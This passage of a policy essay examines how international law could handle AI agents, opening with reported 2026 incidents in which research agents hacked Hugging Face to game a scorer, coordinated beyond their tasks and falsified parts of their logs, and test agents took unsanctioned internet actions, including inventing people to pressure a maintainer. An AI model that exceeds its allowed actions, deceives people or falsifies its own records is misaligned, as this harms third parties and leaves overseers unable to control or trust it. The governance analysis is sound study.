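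Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks because the flaw in question did not allow a break-in. OpenAI had not intended this. The agents looked for a general way to cheat the test's automatic scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The written reasoning shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining it anyway.

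Some of the agents took their instructions from other agents. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others. OpenAI had started every agent involved, but no employee had ordered the steps that led to Hugging Face.

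OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to identify its agents as the source on 20 July. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents had used login credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. An outside investigator who followed those credentials might have suspected the wrong organisation.

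OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, and the model that drove most of the attack was an internal research model that the public could not use. The figures therefore don't show how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. The 700 agents also didn't make their decisions independently, since they were reading one another's messages.

METR's evidence has limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 agent records. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified. The falsifications were small, but they matter for any legal system that relies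 on an agent's own logs. Such a system would have to store the logs where the agent cannot change them.

### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case at the institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

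| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it thinks only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

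The table does not show how often such behaviour occurs, and it is not a reliable ranking of the models. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone. Some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts. It remains unclear when the agents reasoned as if the targets were real and when as if they were part of a fictional exercise.

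There is less evidence from ordinary use. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* describes an Australian man whose agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a Pilates class and cancelled another customer's place. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them (Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that such incidents fall far short of AI escaping human control entirely, and that companies benefit from making their systems sound powerful. Both points are fair, but a hospital that loses its records because of an agent has a legal problem even if the agent isn't powerful.

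### The UN panel's brief

The UN's scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face attack. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He thinks all three were present in July.

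The brief distinguishes this from ordinary error. A system that lacks knowledge or misreads a request usually improves as developers make it more capable. But if a system's actions consistently serve the wrong goal, greater capability can make it better at pursuing that goal, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel had already warned in its preliminary report that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, Rudaw reported.

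The findings most useful for designing institutions concern how much each company and country can see. In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel points out that one company's AI failure can affect other companies and countries, and that each of them sees too few incidents to spot every pattern alone. The panel also finds that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It makes no recommendations and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Much of the brief's evidence about July comes from METR and the two companies, so the brief does not independently confirm what happened.

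### The agent as an instrument

Suppose a firm in state A asks an AI agent running on rented servers in state B to find out what hospitals pay for medical equipment. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in state C and damages the booking system while searching for invoices.

Lawyers who treat the agent as an instrument would hold the firm responsible, much as they would if it had used a faulty machine. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia took this approach after an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it understood as the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. A 2024 UN model law on automated contracts attributes a system's actions to the person using it, and an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to prevent that attribution.

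Chesterman wants minimal transparency rules to ensure that an AI system's actions remain attributable to "human, corporate, or state actors". This would apply whether or not an agent followed its instructions, because it requires only that someone can identify the actor responsible for the agent. He lists this, along with red lines on AI that nobody can control or contain, among the structural challenges that AI poses to existing law. Otherwise, he thinks it goes too far to say that AI requires a complete overhaul of regulation, because most of what AI does falls within existing jurisdictions.

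The hospital's best claim against the firm is probably for negligence. Most computer-crime laws require intent, and here no person intended the break-in. The firm might argue that it could not have foreseen the damage. That argument would have been stronger before July 2026, although a court might still distinguish a hacking test from a routine search for prices.

A state would not normally be responsible for the actions of a private firm's AI agent, but that changes if a ministry runs the agent. Under the rules of state responsibility, an official's conduct in an official capacity counts as the state's even if the official "contravenes instructions". The rule was written for people and institutions, but it would make little sense for a ministry to escape responsibility because an AI agent, rather than an official, had disobeyed its instructions.

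State B has a more limited duty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. State B probably knows nothing about one customer's rented servers, but doing nothing is harder to defend once state C has warned it. Some governments, including Britain's, doubt that this duty yet binds states in cyberspace.

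The instrument approach needs the fewest new laws, and it gives the firm a reason to supervise its agent. It is harder to apply when several firms' agents act together. If one firm's agent persuades another's to enter the hospital, a court has to divide responsibility between two firms that may never have heard of each other. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies international security, warns that agents interacting at scale may behave in ways that are hard to predict and control. The approach also leaves the hospital without a remedy if no one can identify the operator.

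### The agent as a registered object

Governments could regulate AI agents more like aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft on international flights carries identifying marks, and only one state can register it at a time. People who favour this approach want anyone who encounters an aircraft or an agent to be able to find out who is in charge of it. They don't claim that either has duties of its own.

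*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures: identifiers that show an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of the agent's activity. An identifier could name the operator, the model and the server provider, and state what the agent is allowed to do. The operator could sign it cryptographically so that a system receiving it, such as a hospital's computer, could detect a forgery.

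Aviation's method of registering each machine would have to be adapted for AI agents. In a single set of experiments, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, roughly as many as there are airliners in service worldwide, and many ran for only a few days. Registering the operator and each type of deployment would be more practical, with individual copies numbered by software. Registering only the model would not be enough because an agent's risk also depends on its credentials, tools and network access, as Biometric Update points out.

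Technical work on controlling AI agents has begun. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that writes telecoms standards, launched a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, with the backing of 54 governments. Its results feed into a security standards group whose list of projects on agents has grown from eight to 25 in a year. The work covers permissions, monitoring, auditable records and ways to suspend agents. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked companies how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

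In the hospital case, investigators in state C would read the identifier in the hospital's logs and use it to find the agent's operator in state A's register. They could also ask the server company in state B to suspend the agent. The hospital might have the operator's name within minutes instead of after weeks of investigation.

This assumes that an agent keeps its identifier while doing something its operator never authorised. The agent in the British test created false human identities, so it could presumably also have withheld its own. Registration would therefore work only if hospitals, banks and software platforms refused requests from agents without identifiers, or allowed those agents to do very little. Those services would then have to tell unregistered agents from people. They could do so by asking every visitor for proof of identity, but that would considerably reduce privacy.

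### The agent as a holder of duties or rights

Some legal scholars would place duties on the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents in high-stakes settings to obey core parts of the law and to refuse illegal orders from their operators. They compare imposing duties on agents with earlier legal inventions such as corporate personhood, though an agent could have duties without rights. Current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code.

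*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to agents that act for states. Governments would agree on a treaty text and build their agents to treat it as binding. If this worked, each state could trust the others' promises more, because the agents would refuse to help break them. The states would still be responsible for what their agents did, so the agents would not need legal personality under international law.

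A law-following agent would not have entered the hospital's systems, since unauthorised access is a crime in most countries. Avoiding the intrusion would be better for the hospital than any claim for damages. Making an agent follow the law reliably is difficult, however. The agents in METR's records recognised that they were going beyond their tasks and carried on, so knowing a rule is not enough to make an agent follow it. The agent would also need a rule for deciding which law to follow when laws conflict, since copying the hospital's invoices might be legal in state A and illegal in state C.

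*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes rights for future AI systems that pursue their own goals. People would have reason to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system would have reason to stop them. This resembles a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, they could profit from trading with people, and so would have something to lose by attacking.

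Trade might change whether two sides choose to attack each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that each side gets 3 if both are peaceful, 5 if it alone attacks, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 4 to what each side gets when both are peaceful, that outcome is worth 7, and a side that expects the other to be peaceful no longer gains by attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so both sides need some confidence in each other as well as a right to trade.

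The argument applies less well to the agents of 2026, because an agent whose run ends in a few days has little time to benefit from trade. If trade added only 1, peace would be worth 4 and attacking would still be worth 5. Some agents in July risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so perhaps the relevant party is a whole set of copies rather than one copy. But then a court would have to decide which copies belonged to the set and who could represent it.

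Rights would help the hospital only if the agent owned something. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would allow agents to own property, and a court could then order the agent to pay from it. But a firm might try to avoid liability by giving its agents dangerous work and almost no money, much as a company might hide risks in a poorly funded subsidiary. To prevent that, the law would have to keep the firm liable too.

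The table shows how the hospital's prospects depend on what investigators find.

| What investigators find | Agent as instrument | Agent as registered object | Agent with duties or rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm in A can pay | Firm pays if the hospital proves negligence | Same claim, with better evidence from the register and logs | Same claim; the agent's illegal act may suggest poor design |
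| The firm in A is bankrupt | Hospital probably bears the loss | Insurance could pay, if registration requires it | Agent pays if it owns anything |
| Nobody can identify the operator | No one to sue | Server company in B could be penalised for hosting an unregistered agent | Agent may be liable, but the hospital would have to find it |

A sensible treaty could combine the first two approaches by holding operators responsible for their agents and using registration to identify those operators. It could also require, as a safety measure, that registered agents be designed to follow the law. Rights for AI systems seem least urgent, because they address conflicts with systems that have lasting interests, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't establish that current agents have such interests.

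### Finding, stopping and answering for an agent

No single state can handle the hospital case alone. State C has the evidence of damage, state B can reach the servers, and state A can reach the firm. An international body would have to connect them, and it would need four functions that the typologies barely mention.

To identify AI agents across borders, states need a common format for identifiers and must recognize each other's registers. Each state could run its own register, but other states have to be able to query it at any hour and trust the answer. An international body could test the registers with sample queries and publish a list of those that fail, much as the Financial Action Task Force lists countries that neglect its standards. The body should also collect reports of unidentified agents to match cases from different countries.

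Tracing takes over when an identifier is missing or false. Investigators have to follow the agent from the hospital to one provider, then to the next, until they find an operator. If each provider has usable records with probability q, and the trail passes through n providers:

chance of tracing the agent = q^n

If each provider has usable records 90% of the time and their failures are independent, investigators who need records from every provider would succeed 81% of the time across two providers but only 59% across five. A common rule on what providers record and how long they keep it would make usable records more likely. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already requires each member to have a contact point available around the clock, and lets one country ask another to preserve computer data before someone deletes it. It has around 80 members, including the United States but not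 China. But its procedures are for criminal investigations, and an agent may do damage without any person having committed a crime.

Revoking an agent's access everywhere may involve the server company, the model's provider and every service that issued it a password or key. These companies would need a shared, authenticated notice so that nobody could shut down a competitor's agents with a forged notice. The large number of copies makes revocation much harder. If a notice stopped each copy 99% of the time and there were 700 copies, about seven would keep running on average. The chance of stopping all of them would be less than 0.1%, again assuming independent failures. Notices should therefore cover the operator's whole deployment unless there is good reason to think only one copy is at fault.

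Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas that it reasonably suspects has no nationality, without first getting another state's permission. A treaty could similarly let any provider immediately suspend an unidentified AI agent on its own servers. An identified agent would get more protection, such as notice to its operator and a quick appeal, which would give honest operators a reason to register their agents.

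Finally, someone has to be liable for the damage if nobody finds the operator. The treaty could make the server company in state B liable if it had rented computers to a customer without checking the customer's identity. Such checks are plausible, since the US Commerce Department proposed them for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. This rule would encourage providers to check identities and keep records. But the rule would be unfair if the agent had taken over the computers of a school or a small business, because their owners would be victims too. The hospital would then have to rely on a compensation fund.

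A technical standard cannot create this liability. Biometric Update notes that standards can specify how an agent proves its identity and what evidence it leaves, but governments have to decide who must comply and what the penalties are. On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, and pointed to the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He would start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports. Neither would establish whom the hospital could sue, so the negotiators would still have to write a rule on default responsibility.

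## Whether the omissions come from the institutions used as models

No existing organisation has a rule on who pays when nobody can find an AI agent's operator, so negotiators who look only at precedents won't find one to copy. The typologies may have gaps for the same reason. They explain most of their models through existing organisations, and someone who designs an AI body by looking at the IAEA and ICAO could easily leave out whatever those two don't do.

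If the omissions come from the institutions used as models, the typologies should leave out functions that no precedent performs and include those that a precedent does perform. Evidence against either prediction would count against the hypothesis.

The predictions also depend on whether the model was an organisation alone or its whole regime. Compensation for nuclear accidents, for instance, is part of the nuclear regime but is not a task of the IAEA.

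### Eight functions and their precedents

The table includes only organisations that the typologies or the wider debate commonly use as models. The last column shows how many of the three scholarly surveys explain a mechanism for each function.

| Function | Does a named organisation perform it? | Does its wider regime? | Surveys that develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Yes: IAEA and OPCW inspections | Yes | 3 of 3 |
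| Information protection | Yes: OPCW and IAEA secrecy rules | Yes: national clearance rules | 1 of 3 |
| Notification of incidents | Yes: ICAO and WHO reporting rules | Yes: the 1986 nuclear convention | 0 of 3 |
| Emergency halts | No binding power | Partly: Security Council, national regulators | 0 of 3 |
| Dispute settlement | Yes: ICAO's Council | Yes: the ICJ | 0 of 3 |
| Compensation for harm | No, apart from a vaccine scheme that Gavi helped to fund | Yes: nuclear liability conventions | 0 of 3 |
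| Armed forces | Mixed: the OPCW inspects them, ICAO exempts them | Yes: arms-control treaties | 2 of 3 |
| AI agents | No | No | 0 of 3 |

Five of the eight functions have a counterpart in at least one organisation. At least one survey develops three functions, and all three are among those five. This looks like support for the hypothesis, but it could easily be luck. If the surveys had picked three of the eight functions at random, the chance that all three would have a precedent is:

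(5 × 4 × 3) / (8 × 7 × 6) = 18%

The surveys are also not independent of one another. Maas and Villalobos discuss proposals by Ho and colleagues under five of their seven models, so a gap in one paper can reappear in a later one.

The omissions that the choice of model institutions does not explain are more informative than those it does. Existing organisations handle both incident notification and disputes, yet no survey develops either function. Compensation would be a third unexplained omission if the surveys were copying whole regimes.

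The column on regimes needs caution. In *The Continent of International Law*, a study of how states design treaties, Koremenos (2016) complains that scholars have used the word "regime" for almost anything. If the definition were loose enough, nearly every function would appear in some regime, and the prediction that typologies carry over functions from the institutions they use as models would fail almost automatically.

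### Where the gaps match and where they don't

The omission of compensation fits the hypothesis best, provided that the typologies were modelled on organisations and not regimes. Someone who reads only about the IAEA's inspectors would miss the rules on paying victims.

The duty to notify other countries of a nuclear accident comes from the 1986 convention, not from the IAEA's statute. In aviation, however, the duty is part of ICAO's own standards. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens must notify the countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft and, for larger aircraft, ICAO itself. Ho and colleagues use ICAO as a precedent for setting standards, so one of their own models included a notification duty that they could have adapted.

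Dispute settlement is the clearest example of an omission that doesn't come from the institutions used as models. Ho and colleagues use ICAO, the IAEA and CERN as precedents, and all three have procedures for settling disputes, but the paper's list of functions doesn't include dispute settlement. The Chicago Convention gives disputes to ICAO's Council, while the IAEA's statute and CERN's convention send unresolved disputes to the ICJ unless the parties agree on another method. Lack of expertise is an unlikely reason for the omission, because one of the paper's eleven authors, Duncan Snidal, helped to develop a leading theory of how states design institutions.

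Perhaps authors copy what an organisation is famous for rather than everything its treaty contains. The IAEA is famous for inspections, whereas ICAO's Council had never ruled on the merits of a dispute when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023. This version of the hypothesis fits the table better, but it was proposed after the results were known, so it would need testing on new cases.

The papers' coverage of military AI gives the hypothesis some support. ICAO and the IAEA both have military exemptions, and Ho and colleagues, who use both as precedents, say little about military AI. Maas and Villalobos say more, and the proposals they report use different precedents, including the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, and maritime prize law (the old rules on capturing ships in wartime).

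One proposal in their review seems to have inherited a gap directly from the IAEA's statute. Nindler suggests an enforcement agency that would "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of AI to peace, health and prosperity, the same words the statute uses about atomic energy. The agency would also ensure that nobody used its assistance for a military purpose, another phrase from the statute. But this restricts only the help that the agency itself provides, so a state that developed military AI without that help would not break the rule.

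The example of emergency halts suggests that authors can think of functions their model institutions lack. Ho and colleagues cite Rumman Chowdhury's proposal for a body that could order halts, so they evidently knew of the idea and left it out of their list. All three surveys also at least mention AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, although no organisation has ever governed such systems. The lack of a precedent didn't stop people from raising either issue, but it may have made both harder to work out in detail.

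### Why people copy familiar institutions

Several theories explain why people might model a new institution on an existing one. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. He argues that officials use historical analogies to judge what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and which options will succeed. The Korean War suggested that intervention could work, while the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu suggested the opposite, and Korea had more influence. Khong also found that people tend to choose analogies for their surface similarities and keep them when contrary evidence appears. This would help explain the appeal of the IAEA as a model for AI institutions, since nuclear technology and AI are both powerful and dangerous, even if they differ in other ways.

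Snidal, who also worked on the AI typology, wrote *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013) with Jupille and Mattli. The book's theory is that governments lack the time and information to compare every possible institution, so they settle for one that seems good enough. They usually start with the institution they already use. If it doesn't work, they look for another existing one, then try to change one, and create something new only as a last resort.

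Recent experience with AI fits this order. *International AI Institutions* notes strong trends towards extending existing rules or adapting existing bodies. According to Chesterman, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new structure when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. Typologies mostly cover new institutions, which governments try last. A typology may therefore omit a function, such as hearing disputes, because an existing body like the ICJ could perform it.

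Copelovitch and Putnam, in *Design in Context* (2014), argue that theories of treaty design neglect earlier agreements between the same partners. If a design has worked for two governments before, it should influence what they sign next. By this reasoning, an AI agreement between the United States and China would borrow more from treaties both have accepted, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, than from the most famous organisation.

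These theories are mainly about governments. Scholars writing a typology can include a compensation fund without persuading anyone to pay into it, so familiar models should constrain them less than they constrain diplomats.

Koremenos puts much less weight on copying. She argues that states choose clauses to suit the problem they are trying to solve rather than follow a standard template. In some environmental agreements, each state benefits from letting the others do the work, so a third party that settles disputes and sets penalties is useful. Such a third party is less useful for technical standards, because although states may argue over which standard to adopt, none gains much by departing from it once they have agreed.

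This distinction would justify only part of the omission in Ho and colleagues' typology. Their Governance Organization could harmonise rules without much need for a dispute procedure. But they also consider letting it monitor states that have reasons to undercut one another's commitments, and Koremenos's theory would predict a dispute procedure in that case.

### How often treaties contain the missing clauses

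Koremenos tested her theory on a random sample of 234 UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. To keep causes separate from results, one group of researchers first judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and another group answered more than 500 questions about its design (Koremenos 2009, a working paper with the same title as the later book).

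| Type of clause | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 70% |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Dispute settlement | About half |
| Escape | 19% |

The figures for withdrawal and escape come from the book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*. An escape clause lets a state set aside an obligation in difficult circumstances, whereas an emergency halt would impose a new obligation on a developer. Only 13 agreements in the sample, about 6%, had no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no time limit.

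All three surveys develop verification and none develops dispute settlement. Treaties contain monitoring and dispute clauses about equally often, so this imbalance doesn't reflect treaties in general. It may reflect the field from which the surveys' examples come. In Koremenos's sample, 63% of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements, so anyone who thinks of AI as a weapon is likely to think of inspections. Dispute clauses also vary by field, appearing in fewer than a third of environmental agreements and in about twice that share of human rights agreements.

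Of the seven organisations that recur in the debate, two, the IPCC and the FATF, have no founding treaty. The founding treaties of the other five all contain a dispute settlement clause, compared with about half of typical international agreements. If authors had copied these treaties closely, dispute settlement should have been one of the easiest functions to notice.

Ho and colleagues may have left out dispute settlement because they thought of it as a standard clause that lawyers would add later. They also leave out withdrawal, which 70% of treaties provide for, but that is reasonable because withdrawal is not a task for an institution. Leaving out disputes is harder to justify in this way, because ICAO's Council has to hear them, which takes up its time and affects who should sit on it.

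A narrow focus on organisations could also have contributed to the omissions. Koremenos criticised earlier research for concentrating on bodies with "hallways and bathrooms" and missing other forms of cooperation. The average agreement in her sample doesn't create an intergovernmental body. The same focus could leave the nuclear liability conventions out of a typology, because they have no well-known headquarters or inspectors, even though they matter a great deal to victims.

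### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Matthijs Maas, co-author of the literature review, complains in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) that responses to new technology often rest on "shallow analogies" to past technologies or older institutions, as Chesterman quotes in his review of the book. Maas is criticising how regulators respond, not typologies, including the one he helped to write.

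Ian Stewart, as Maas and Villalobos report, thinks people who propose an IAEA for AI have picked the wrong part of the agency. Its inspectors account for nuclear material, and AI systems can't be safeguarded in the same way. He prefers as a model the agency's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, whose teams assess whether a country has adequate rules and preparations for protecting its nuclear facilities.

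Stewart's alternative would be less intrusive and probably easier to negotiate. But the teams visit only countries that invite them, so they would be of little use against a government hiding a training run.

His criticism also complicates the hypothesis. One organisation can supply several models, so choosing to copy the IAEA doesn't determine what a typology will contain. Ho and colleagues use the agency twice, once for monitoring and once for its nuclear fuel bank. They left out other parts of it, so at least some of the gaps come from their selection.

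Other critics doubt the comparison as a whole. Kaushik and Korda say that regulating AI indiscriminately would be like regulating the idea of nuclear fission. Drexel and Depp think such close oversight would be too difficult to negotiate even if it worked technically.

The IAEA's slow development also makes it a problematic model. The agency began in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers in 1997. Sepasspour and Law both point to these delays. People who want an IAEA for AI usually have the mature agency in mind, but governments may only be willing to create something like the agency as it was in 1957.

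### Other reasons for the gaps

The simplest alternative explanation for an omission is a paper's declared scope. Trager and colleagues limited their scheme to civilian AI, so their omission of armed forces shouldn't be attributed to their use of ICAO as a model. Maas and Villalobos set aside treaties that create no institution, which removes many possible sources of liability rules. A general statement that a list is non-exhaustive explains less, because it applies equally to every omission and doesn't show why Ho and colleagues left out disputes but kept safety research.

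Authors may also leave out what they think governments would never accept. Ho and colleagues call agreements on states' own AI development "the more distant case" and expect some governments to fear secret violations. This is a good explanation for their brief treatment of military AI.

Political feasibility does not explain the other gaps well. The typologies include some ambitious ideas, such as international inspections of data centres. Maas and Villalobos describe Daniel Dewey's plan for a single project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, which Dewey himself thinks may be politically intractable. A duty to report incidents would require much less of governments. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in 2026, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres. If authors had ranked functions by feasibility, incident reporting should have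 received more attention than inspections.

The state of AI in 2023 best explains the thin treatment of agents. Ho and colleagues were mainly concerned with people misusing AI to make chemicals or malicious software, and with accidents in high-stakes uses. According to Chesterman, excitement about AI agents peaked only in 2025, so authors in 2023 could hardly have designed rules for thousands of agents that pass work to one another.

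Compensation is different because Ho and colleagues based part of their case for international governance on harm that crosses borders, so the question of who would pay for that harm was already relevant. The European Commission had proposed its AI Liability Directive a year before their paper.

A literature review can report only what other people have suggested, which explains much of what Maas and Villalobos leave out about emergencies and courts. The question is then whether the 49 proposals were copied from familiar organisations. If they were, the review would have inherited those organisations' gaps. This explanation doesn't apply to Ho and colleagues, who drew up their own list of functions.

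### Copying clauses instead of organisations

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues borrows more systematically than any of the typologies, naming a precedent for each article. The preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The commentary on Article I cites that treaty and also a protocol on blinding laser weapons, which is an example of banning a technology before it spreads. Article XI adapts its dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

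Borrowing heavily from existing institutions need not leave a gap on disputes. Anyone who goes through a treaty article by article will come to the dispute clause, whereas someone who pictures an organisation may think only of its inspectors. Scher and colleagues also note that separate agreements created the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits on American and Soviet weapons, and they expect several agreements to cover the contents of their own draft.

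The comparison with the typologies is suggestive but not conclusive, because the draft differs from them in other ways. It appeared two years later and has a narrower aim. It is also a treaty text, so it had to address what happens when states disagree. It might have included a dispute clause even without the chemical convention as a model.

The draft also has a gap that did not come from its models. It borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not the rule that bars the accusing and accused states from voting on the inspection. Scher and colleagues, who wanted both powers to join, chose a different rule. They also warn that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a mechanism, not that it will work.

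### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could start with the 49 proposals in the literature review, recording the precedents each one cites, its date, its declared scope and which of the eight functions it develops. If copying contributes to the omissions, proposals should resemble the precedents they cite more than they resemble other proposals from the same year.

A few cases suggest that the omissions do come from the institutions used as models. Gutierrez refers to Interpol and the WTO's dispute system, and proposes alerts and an arbitration board. Nemitz refers to the law of the sea and proposes a court. But Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Whitfield that is modeled on the UN climate convention and adds inspections of military AI, which have no counterpart in that convention.

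Even a strong pattern would leave the direction of influence unclear. Gutierrez may have thought of an arbitration board because he was reading about the WTO, or he may have already wanted a board and looked for a respectable precedent. Published papers rarely show which came first.

An experiment could control that order. Researchers would ask teams of lawyers and policy specialists to design an AI institution and randomly assign each team one of three briefings. One briefing would describe the IAEA as an organisation, another the whole nuclear regime, and the third only the harms AI might cause. Half the teams in each group would also read about the agent incidents of 2026, and half would be told to ignore political feasibility. Graders who didn't know which briefing a team had received would score its design on the eight functions.

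If 20% of the teams with the IAEA briefing and 60% of those with the regime briefing proposed a compensation scheme, the experiment would need only about 25 teams in each of those two groups to detect the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. If the two groups produced similar designs, and teams included compensation only when told to ignore politics, feasibility would be the better explanation for the omission. If only the briefing on harms led teams to propose compensation, the problem would be starting from precedents at all, and choosing better ones would not fix it.
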